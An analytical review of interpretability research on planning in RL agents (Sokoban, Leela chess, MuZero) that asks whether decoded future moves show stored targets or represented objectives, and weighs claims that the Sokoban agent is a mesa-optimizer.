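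Simmons-Edler and colleagues then trained a linear decoder for each distance in time on the first 75% of each episode and tested it on the rest. The decoders predicted the agent's position better than a baseline of average displacement up to 50 to 100 steps into the future and equally far into the past. The researchers interpret this as a capacity for long-range memory and planning.

The similar range in both directions suggests a simpler explanation. The activations contain the agent's present position, because training required it, and the present position helps predict where the agent was and where it will be. Suppose an agent wanders at random and moves one square east or west on half of its steps. After 100 steps, it will typically be about $\sqrt{50}$, or 7, squares east or west of where it was. In an arena 96 squares wide, guessing without any knowledge of a plan that the agent has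 stayed put would be fairly accurate.

The paper also describes the label as the agent's displacement from its current position. If so, guessing that the agent stays put would do no better than the baseline, but knowing its position would still help predict the label, because an agent near the eastern edge has probably come from further west and will probably go back there.

When the researchers removed the position training, the decoders' accuracy fell to chance. This fits the simpler explanation, although an agent might also need to know its position to plan. The agents without this training did worse in large arenas but moved in much the same patterns. The drop in accuracy also qualifies the claim in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* that planning-like behaviour arises "purely through emergent dynamics", since the decodable positions depended on an added training objective.

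The decoders for the past and the future relied on partly different activations, and the difference grew with distance. This suggests that the activations encode more than the agent's present position, though its direction of travel might explain some of the difference. A baseline decoder given only the present position and direction would test both explanations.

The agents' choices of where to eat would make a better label. Simmons-Edler and colleagues analysed 7,978 decisions to return to a food patch, treating each as made 50 steps before the agent ate. The agents favoured patches they had visited recently and patches where they had seen more cows. The analysis used each patch's history, not the agents' activations. If a probe could decode the choice 50 steps early, among patches at similar distances and with similar histories, that result would be much harder to explain by the agent's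 current position.

### What is decodable and what affects the current action

All these curves describe a decodable horizon. The causal horizon is the largest $k$ at which changing the agent's representation of an event $k$ steps ahead changes its current action. The executable horizon is the length of the task the agent can complete. A robot that keeps its left hand on the wall can leave a long maze without representing any of the route, so its executable horizon is long while the other two are close to zero.

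Probes can also decode moves further ahead than those that measurably affect the agent's choice. Cruz's probes could read the opponent's second and fourth moves from the chess network, but patching the landing squares of those moves had no significant direct effect on the first move. The information may still affect the choice indirectly or through several squares together, and patching one square could miss such effects.

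In Sokoban, the evidence for a causal horizon covers much shorter distances than the decoded routes. Bush and colleagues changed the agent's current push by adding a direction at a corridor entrance, so a later step in the route can affect the current one, but the entrance was close by. The channel edits in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* aimed to change the next action. Their success rates, of up to 99.7%, measure control over that action, not the influence of a push 40 steps away.

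To measure a causal horizon, researchers would need levels in which the distant event matters to the current move. If there is only one way through a corridor, changing the tenth push gives the agent no reason to change the first, so a failed intervention would not show how far ahead it plans. The corridor levels that Bush and colleagues built are a good starting point because the box at the far end determines the correct first push. Researchers could remove the decoded path at the far end of corridors of different lengths and see at which lengths the agent goes back to the losing push. They would have to allow the same thinking time before and after each edit, since the change needs several ticks to travel back to the agent.

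## Is the target stored apart from the route?

Decoded box routes in Sokoban usually end on a target, regardless of their length. The agent could first choose where the box should go and then plan a route there. It could also extend routes across the board until one connects a box to a target, without separately representing the box's destination.

### Markers, assignments and routes

Suppose a level has two boxes, 1 and 2, and two free targets, P and Q. The network could hold three kinds of information about them. A marker records that there is a target at P, which is copied from the observation and doesn't depend on what the agent intends to do. An assignment records that box 1 goes to P and box 2 goes to Q. A route records the squares and directions of a box's journey, and the last push may happen to end at P.

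The boxes are interchangeable, so the agent wins no matter which box ends up on which target. With four boxes and four targets, there are 4! = 24 possible pairings, although walls may rule out many of them.

Researchers can also easily find an assignment that the network doesn't store. If the decoded arrows lead from box 1 to P, anyone can follow them and conclude that box 1 is assigned to P. A strong enough probe for the assignment could do the same, so its success might show only that the network stores the route. To learn more, researchers have to change one of the three things while holding the others fixed, and see what follows. The table gives the expected results when box 1 has a route to P but could reach Q just as easily.

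| What the network uses | Remove the marker at P | Erase the route to P |
|---|---|---|
| Routes that do not depend on markers | The route stays | The new route need not end on a target |
| Markers and routes | The route fades or moves to Q | The new route leads to P or Q, whichever connects first |
| Markers, routes and an assignment | The route fades or moves to Q | The new route leads to P |

Removing the marker tests whether the route depends on it, but only erasing the route can reveal an assignment stored separately. A stronger test would change the assignment itself. If researchers switched box 1's target from P to Q in one place and the network then redrew the whole route, the assignment would control the route. They should also try the reverse, writing in a route to Q and checking whether the assignment changes to match. If it always did, the assignment might only summarize the route.

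### What marks a target in the Sokoban network

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* examined a network with 96 channels. Eight are entity channels, which mostly mark targets and sometimes boxes or the agent. They are close to a copy of the board. A regression on features of the current board reconstructed their activations with a correlation of 70.7%. Adding the agent's future moves raised this only to 76.7%, but made far more difference for the box-movement channels.

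Different channels mark different things. One in the first layer is high at targets and low at boxes and the agent, while another mainly marks the agent. Taufeeque and colleagues found a channel in the third layer whose positive values pick out free targets and unplaced boxes with an F1 of 92.8%, and whose negative values pick out filled targets with an F1 of 93.0%.

Another channel in the third layer marks all four targets with an F1 of 97.8%, making it one of the most accurate markers in the network. But it also responds weakly to the future positions of boxes, and *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* classifies it as a path channel. Markers and routes are therefore less clearly separated than the count of eight suggests.

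Target signals start routes and stop them from overshooting. They don't depend on which box is coming, so the network can't use them to determine which box belongs at which target.

The network needs some of these markers. According to the channel notes in the same paper, removing one second-layer channel that marks targets and boxes changed 18 of 20 levels. The test is crude because it removes every target from the channel at once, along with some information about where the agent will go. It doesn't show where the routes would lead if a single target moved.

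The Sokoban network therefore represents targets apart from routes, but only as markers. The rough target position that Arghal and colleagues decoded from a language model in a maze is similar, because the prompt had already given that position.

### When a box changes its target

Bush and colleagues show five levels in which the decoded routes of two boxes first lead to the same target, and one route then switches to another. In one of these levels, the routes of both left-hand boxes lead to the leftmost target for the first three ticks. The upper box can't reach any other target, so the agent would lose the level by putting the lower box there. Over the next two ticks, the lower box's route switches to a target at the top right. The researchers take this as evidence that the agent has learned that a box fills the target it lands on.

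The switch might not need an assignment. Routes grow backwards from every target, and one from the top right could reach the lower box but not the upper one. It would then compete with the lower box's existing route at that box's square. If the new route won, the correct box would switch, although nothing in the network represented that the upper box needed the leftmost target. This explanation is incomplete, because the competition usually favours the route that connects first. Something must have weakened the lower box's original route, and none of the Sokoban studies has identified it.

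Taufeeque and colleagues describe a failure which suggests that if the agent assigns boxes to targets, it does so unreliably. In one training level, the agent keeps trying to put both right-hand boxes on the same target. It pushes one box onto the target, removes it, pushes the other one on, and starts again. They compare this to Sussman's anomaly, a problem from 1973 that defeats planners which work on one subgoal at a time. An agent that had firmly assigned each box its own target would not behave this way. Such levels are rare, however, and the agent usually resolves conflicts between boxes.

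A box can also keep its target while its route changes. When Bush and colleagues blocked a decoded route with a new wall, the new route led to the same target in at least four of their five examples. A stored assignment of the box to that target would explain this, but so would the lack of another suitable target. To tell these explanations apart, the levels would need a second free target that the box could reach just as easily.

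Their box-rerouting experiment has the same limitation, because its levels leave only one obvious target for the steered box. That target stayed on the board throughout, so new path segments could keep growing from it, and a network that assigned no target to the box would have brought it to the same place. The experiment shows that the route can change while the destination stays the same, but the board alone could have kept the destination fixed.

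### Probes for the next box and the next target

Bush and colleagues tried alternative labels, but none paired a box with a target. Taufeeque and colleagues came closer with probes for the next box and the next target. The next-box label is 1 at the square of the box the agent will move next and 0 everywhere else. The next-target label marks the target the agent will fill next in the same way. The table compares these probes with the direction probes on hard levels. The causal effect is the average share of cases in which editing the activations changed the agent's action to match the edit.

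| Probe | F1 (%) | Causal effect (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Box direction | 86.4 | 49.3 |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5 |
| Agent direction | 72.3 | 7.1 |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6 |

The score for the next target is less impressive than it looks. Suppose the agent spends equal amounts of time with four, three, two and one targets still free. Someone who picks one of the free targets at random would be right in

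$$\frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{3}+\frac{1}{2}+1\right) \approx 52\%$$

of cases, which with one guess per board is also the F1. The real proportions are unknown, and a linear probe that looks at each square separately couldn't apply this rule exactly. The hard levels may also have lowered the score. The agent solves only 42.8% of them without extra thinking time, and once it is stuck there may be no next target to predict. Even so, an F1 of 54.3% is weak evidence that the network represents its next target.

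The next-box probe does better, but it also needs a stronger baseline. The next box is often the one the agent is already pushing or the nearest one, so a simple rule could pick it out. The probe could also be relying on route information. The short-term path channels are active for upcoming pushes, so a box with strong activity there is likely to move soon.

The low causal effects fit this explanation. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* argues that the earlier probes put weight on channels that only correlate with the plan, and editing those channels would have little effect. But the test may also miss real effects. Two targets can require the same first push, so changing the target might not change the agent's next action.

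Even perfect scores on both labels wouldn't show that the agent has assigned a particular box to a particular target. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way and then works on another, so the next box to move may not be the one that fills the next target.

Taufeeque and colleagues also searched without choosing labels in advance. They trained sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a larger set of features, with only a few active at once. The interpretable features they list mark targets, free targets, filled targets and the agent's next move. Individual channels already represented all the interpretable features they found. But the autoencoders processed each square separately, so they could have found a pairing only if it was stored at a single square, such as the box's own.

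Two channels described informally in the notes in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* may be worth a closer look. One is for upward pushes but sometimes also marks the next target. The other shows lines from boxes to targets that light up when the agent comes close to the box. The paper doesn't test whether the network uses either channel to determine where a box should go.

### Editing the target but not the board

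The Sokoban studies have edited target information without changing the board, but these edits don't show whether a target controls a route. Removing the second-layer channel affected every target at once, and when Taufeeque and colleagues made edits with the next-target probe, they measured only the effect on the agent's action. None of the studies reports changing one target's marker, or an assignment, and then checking whether the network rebuilt the box's route. To test this, researchers could use a level with one box and two targets, P and Q, that are equally easy to reach. They would wait until the network had formed a route to P, then edit the marker channels at P to make it look filled. They would have to repeat the edit at every tick, because the encoder keeps supplying the real board.

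If the route to P disappeared and a new one formed to Q, including on squares the researchers hadn't edited, that would show that the marker controls the route. Two comparisons would help rule out the possibility that the edit merely disrupted the agent. An edit of the same size at an empty square should leave the route unchanged, and so should making Q look filled while the box is heading for P. A more striking test would be to add a false marker to an empty square and see whether the agent pushes the box there.

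Replacing everything the encoder sends about P would in effect show the network a different board, so researchers should change only the channels that hold the marker after the encoder has run. There is some reason to expect this to work, because the backtracking test in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* made the network draw a route through a wall that was still on the board.

Editing an assignment is harder, because researchers first have to find one. They could use levels in which the box must travel along a corridor before the routes to P and Q split. A wall beyond the fork would block P on one board and Q on another. The first pushes are the same on both boards, so the path channels at the box's square should be nearly the same too. Any remaining difference there might encode the destination.

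The researchers could then copy the activations at the box's square from each board into a third board, where both ways are open. If the route beyond the fork matched the one on the board the activations came from, the box's square would hold information about the destination that the nearby route doesn't. If the route didn't match, the network might store the assignment elsewhere or have no assignment at all.

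### Which box comes first

Placing one box before another is a subgoal, and the order can determine whether a level is solvable. In an example from Taufeeque and colleagues, the agent without extra thinking time moves box C one square and then, while trying to place box A, blocks box B from its target. With six thinking steps, it places A first and leaves room for B.

In another level, the agent solves the puzzle with or without thinking time, but in a different order. Without thinking time, it pushes box C part of the way, places A and B, and then finishes with C and D. With thinking time, it places B first, then A, C and D, which takes longer. The boxes apparently go to the same targets both times, so which boxes go to which targets doesn't determine the order. Extra computation can change the order even when that doesn't help.

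Taufeeque and colleagues point out that a map of box directions doesn't include the order of the pushes. Other parts of the plan contain some of this order. The agent's own decoded path leads from where it stands to the first box it will push. The short-term and long-term path channels also separate pushes in about the next 10 steps from later ones. This separation gives the order of two pushes from the same square, but not the order of two boxes that are both more than 10 steps away and never cross paths.

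Where two routes cross, the order in which the boxes arrive can even determine which target each one reaches. Suppose the network stores "right" for the next push from a square and "down" for a later one. The first box to arrive will go right and the second will go down. If the agent brought the boxes there in the opposite order, they would swap targets, though the stored directions at that square would be the same. In such a level, the network could get every box to a target without representing which box goes where.

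The order of the boxes can also follow from conflicts between routes. When Bush and colleagues steered the agent's own path at a corridor entrance, the agent often dealt with the far box before placing the near one. They changed the order by editing one step of a route, without editing any separate record of the order.

Routes don't yet fully explain the order in which the agent pushes boxes, such as when it leaves one box partway to work on another. Researchers could test this directly with two boxes that have separate routes and can be pushed in either order. They could strengthen the short-term activation at the box the agent normally leaves until later, while keeping both routes intact. If the agent then went to that box first and carried on normally, the timing in the path channels would be enough to set the order. If it soon returned to its original order, something else in the network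 would probably be storing that order.

### No target tile in chess

In chess, the network's target is not marked on the board, and the square a move lands on is only part of the route. In the knight puzzle, the rook goes to h4 because it gives checkmate from there. Checkmate means that the king is under attack and has no legal escape, which depends on the whole position. A different piece on a different square can also give checkmate, and in most positions h4 has no special importance.

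The finding that the activations at h4 affect the knight move therefore concerns the line of play, not a separately stored target. To find such a target, researchers would need activations that indicate a coming checkmate whichever piece gives it and wherever it happens. They would then need to take a position with two good continuations, one leading to mate and the other winning a queen, and test whether changing those activations made the network switch to the other line. The vectors that Schut and colleagues found in AlphaZero have some of this generality, since they capture what better lines have in common without specifying the moves. But those vectors came from comparing whole lines of play, and a feature that good lines share may not be the network's target.

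## From decoded moves to an objective

Even a clear assignment of boxes to targets would show only where the agent is taking each box, not whether it would rather place four boxes slowly or three quickly. To get from decoded moves to an objective, an argument needs four premises:

1. A probe can decode the agent's future moves from its activations.
2. Those moves affect what the agent does now.
3. The agent selected them because of where they lead.
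4. The agent represents the standard by which it selected them.

An agent that meets all four conditions has a represented objective, but an agent can meet one condition without meeting the next. It can forecast its moves without using the forecast. It can follow a route produced by a simple rule, regardless of where the route ends. It can also favour moves with good results without storing any standard for what makes a result good, because training built that preference into many small rules.

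### How far each agent gets

| Agent | Moves decodable | Moves affect the choice | Selected for where they lead | Standard represented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent Sokoban agent | yes | yes | partly | disputed |
| Leela's chess network | in selected puzzles | in many of them | some evidence | not found |
| MuZero | directly from the search | by design | by design | as predicted rewards and values |
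| Language model in text mazes | weakly | not shown | not shown | not shown |

MuZero gets furthest, but only because its designers wrote the ranking of lines into its search. It still has to learn when to predict a reward, and it could learn the wrong rule. In Sokoban, it might learn that a box earns a point on a target, or on any tile of the target's colour, and both rules would be equally accurate in training.

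There is strong evidence that the decoded moves affect the Sokoban agent's current choice, but weaker evidence that the agent selects them for their results. When the network drops a route that runs into a dead end, it is responding to whether the route is possible. An agent with no preference among the results it could achieve would do the same. To test whether the agent prefers some results to others, researchers need routes that it can complete but that end differently.

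The corridor levels of Bush and colleagues seem to offer such a choice. The agent can push the nearby box for one immediate point, or keep the level solvable and earn the ten-point bonus. When given time to think, it usually keeps the level solvable, but it could do this just by looking for routes that are compatible with one another. Pushing the nearby box blocks the agent's path to the other box, so the network can reject that push without comparing one point with ten.

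The longer-route experiment in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* is closer to a test of ranking. Both routes ended on the same target, so their outcomes differed only in step penalties. The network chose the worse route, which was six squares longer and added about 0.6 in penalties if we ignore any difference in walking between pushes.

In chess, disturbing the continuation of one promising line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of a rival line. This suggests that the network chooses first moves partly based on what follows them. Nobody has found what makes a continuation count as good to the network.

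### Three explanations of the same moves

One explanation is objective-led search, in which the network stores a standard for good results, generates possible routes and keeps those that score well. The best argument for it is the Sokoban agent's flexibility. The agent plans routes for extra boxes, finds ways around new walls and, given time, passes up an easy point to keep the level solvable. A single stored standard would explain all of this without a separate rule for each situation.

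Another explanation is rule-built look-ahead, in which the network computes future moves and uses them, but local rules determine each step, such as continuing straight until something blocks the way. Training kept these rules because they led to reward, and nothing in the network compares the results with a standard. The best evidence for this explanation is that researchers can see such rules in the Sokoban network's weights. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* reports that the competition between directions took shape within about the first 19 million of the 2 billion training steps and kept the same form afterwards.

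The decoded moves could also be a habit forecast, meaning that the network chooses its moves in some other way and separately predicts what it will do. Such a prediction would be useful because training also requires the network to estimate future reward, and every step reduces that reward. The Sokoban network probably computes its value estimate by counting the active squares in its path channels, so the decoded route does seem to serve as a forecast, though it may have other functions too.

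The explanations make different predictions:

| Test | Objective-led search | Rule-built look-ahead | Habit forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the decoded route | The moves change | The moves change | Only the value estimate changes |
| Offer a worse route that connects sooner | The agent rejects it | The agent takes it | No clear prediction |
| Edit the standard for good results | Routes change on all kinds of boards | There is no such standard to edit | There is no such standard to edit |

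The habit forecast does not fully explain the Sokoban results, because editing the route changes the agent's moves. The probes also decoded routes on boards with no agent, where there was no future behaviour to forecast.

The overridden solutions in chess are also evidence against the view that the decoded moves are only a forecast. Probes could decode how the winning line continued even though the network was about to play something else. Cutting the link from the later move often removed the winning move from the lead in the middle of the computation, so the information about the later move also affected how the network ranked the first move. That information could still include a forecast of what the network would do after the winning move. The forecast would be correct, since Sandmann and colleagues selected puzzles in which the network finds the later moves once it has the right first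 one.

The moves decoded from the language model in text mazes may still be just a forecast of its habits, because nobody has shown that they influence its choice.

In the longer-route experiment, the network took the longer route because of how that route connected. This favours rule-built look-ahead over objective-led search in Sokoban. The experiment used only one level, with an artificial starting state, so it shows that the rules can override route length but not how often they do.

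The overridden chess solutions are also hard to explain by a single objective that controls the choice, because neither the look-ahead nor the value estimate determined the move. Sandmann and colleagues found that the network still solved 63.4% of these puzzles after the last attention step, so in most cases it switched to the wrong move in the final feed-forward step, which processes each square separately. This looks more like a late adjustment towards a familiar kind of move than a comparison of results. The network can rate a position well when given it as input, but it doesn't reliably apply the same standard to each possible move in a single pass.

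### What counts as representing a goal

A definition of a goal makes it easier to say what evidence is missing. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) give goals two main properties: they control rational behaviour, and they combine systematically with other goals and with knowledge about the world. Abel and Ho add that these are not necessary and sufficient conditions, so an agent might still have a goal if one property is missing.

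Psychologists contrast goals with habits, which may continue when they no longer make sense. They test for the difference by making a previously rewarding outcome unrewarding. For example, if they move the water in a maze and a rat with little training stops going to the old place, they take this as evidence of a goal.

Combining goals is different from combining behaviours. In Abel and Ho's example, a rat wants a large cheese and a small blue one in one situation, and the large cheese and a small pink one in another. Averaging its routes in the two situations might take it straight to the large cheese, missing both small ones. A rat that combined the goals would plan a new route past all three.

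These tests are less decisive for the Sokoban network. If researchers added blue targets and trained the agent further to avoid them, it might simply stop starting routes from them. Because the network uses the same weights at every square, this would change its behaviour all over the board at once, much as a change of goal would. Local rules could also combine two requirements by extending routes towards targets and sending negative values back from squares to avoid.

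Abel and Ho also separate the form of a goal from its meaning. In reinforcement learning, the form is a set of reward numbers, and the meaning is the preference between policies that those numbers imply. Doubling every reward changes the numbers but not the preference. Goals with different wording can mean nearly the same thing, such as "eat out less" and "cook at home more". A researcher who finds activations that track reward therefore still has to show which policies those activations make the agent prefer.

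### Boxes, reward and the end of the level

In Sokoban training, several possible objectives recommend the same behaviour. When the last box reaches the last target, the agent earns a point and a ten-point bonus, the level ends and the step penalties stop. Let $\pi^*$ be a policy that solves every training level in the fewest steps. Ignoring discounting, it is among the best policies by all three standards:

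$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_\pi U_{\text{boxes}}(\pi)\ \cap\ \arg\max_\pi U_{\text{reward}}(\pi)\ \cap\ \arg\max_\pi U_{\text{end}}(\pi)$$

Here $U_{\text{boxes}}$ counts boxes on targets, $U_{\text{reward}}$ sums the reward, and $U_{\text{end}}$ is higher the sooner the level ends. A decoded plan that moves boxes onto targets is consistent with all three.

Levels that the agent can no longer solve might show which of these standards it follows. Taufeeque and colleagues report that once the agent has made a level unsolvable, it walks in circles until time runs out. But if it has already placed every box it can, no other behavior would be better by any of these standards, so the circling is little evidence of which one it follows.

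Researchers could test this by adding an exit tile that ends the level. During training, the exit would appear only in rooms without boxes, so the agent would learn what the exit does without learning when to choose it over a box. Changing the rewards alone wouldn't work, because the agent sees only the board and couldn't detect the change.

In the test levels, two boxes are already on targets and a third is stuck in a corner, so the agent can't get the bonus. The fourth box can still reach a free target, and the exit is next to the agent. Placing that box before leaving takes 5 extra moves in one level and 30 in another. At 0.1 points per move, the extra moves subtract 0.5 and 3 points, and placing the box adds 1.

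| What the agent pursues | Detour of 5 moves | Detour of 30 moves |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes on targets | Places the box | Places the box |
| Reward | Places the box, then leaves | Leaves immediately |
| The end of the level | Leaves immediately | Leaves immediately |

An agent that pursues reward should switch its choice when the detour reaches about 10 moves, or slightly fewer if it discounts later rewards. An agent whose look-ahead is built from rules would probably be influenced more by turns in the route, or by whether the path to the exit connects before the path to the box. Researchers should vary these features of the route separately from the number of moves. They should also test several trained copies, because a network that has never seen boxes and an exit together may respond to whichever signal happens to be stronger.

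None of the Sokoban studies has run levels like these. Even a clean switch at 10 moves would show only that the agent behaves as if it ranked outcomes by reward. To show that it represents this standard, researchers would need to find activations that set the switching point, edit them and see the point move on many different boards.

### What the researchers claim

FAR AI released its copy of the Sokoban agent in 2024 and described it as a mesa-optimizer, the kind of learned optimizer that Hubinger and colleagues had warned about. The evidence was behavioural. The agent paced, and it gained from thinking time. This doesn't show that the agent meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition, which requires both search and an explicitly represented objective. Taufeeque and colleagues also reported, with low confidence, that the agent does not search, which would mean it isn't a mesa-optimizer.

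*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* makes the claim again with much better evidence. It says that "agentic mesa-optimizers" exist, citing the network's planning process and what it calls a learned value function. It describes the difference between this function and the training reward as benign, because the function merely ignores plan length.

If the network computes its overall value estimate by counting the squares in its plan, as the paper suggests, that estimate can't be the standard that selects the plan. A better candidate is the strength of the activations along each route, which the network represents and uses to choose between routes. This gives the claim some basis, but the strength mostly reflects how well a route connects, and nobody has shown that it ranks the results for the whole level. The claim is still too strong under Hubinger and colleagues' definition.

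Bush and colleagues claim less. In their working definition, a planning agent forms, evaluates and acts on plans. They relate this to definitions from classical AI, where a planner looks for actions that reach a goal state, and from neuroscience, where it selects actions by how desirable their outcomes are. Both assume a goal or a scale of desirability. The working definition doesn't say how the agent must represent either, and Bush and colleagues' probes didn't look for such a representation.

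Jenner, in personal reflections on the chess project, called the results "only mildly useful for AI safety". Learned search matters most for safety if it comes with a compact objective that someone could find and replace, and Jenner thought Leela's network was unlikely to have one. The network could use many chess-specific rules to compare several lines without explicitly representing the aim of winning. It could also look ahead without comparing lines, by checking one promising line and playing a safe move if that line fails.

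### An objective built into the planning

A defender of the mesa-optimizer claim can reply that an objective doesn't have to be stored separately. The Sokoban network heads for targets because targets start routes, and it usually takes short routes because they tend to connect first. Together, rules like these can produce consistent preferences between outcomes. The agent might even pass Abel and Ho's tests, which are more about how goals shape behaviour than where a network stores them.

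This is a reasonable use of the word "objective", and an agent with an implicit objective could still competently pursue the wrong thing. However, the reply no longer assumes that the agent represents its standard of selection. Decoding the plan can then reveal what the agent intends to do on this board, but there may be nothing else to decode that would show what it would prefer on another.

To predict those preferences, researchers would have to work out how the rules behave in each new kind of situation. An implicit preference can also disappear when conditions change, as the preference for short routes did in the longer-route experiment, and it is harder to edit. The Sokoban agent's preference for short routes has no weights of its own, so researchers would have to change the kernels that extend every route to remove it.
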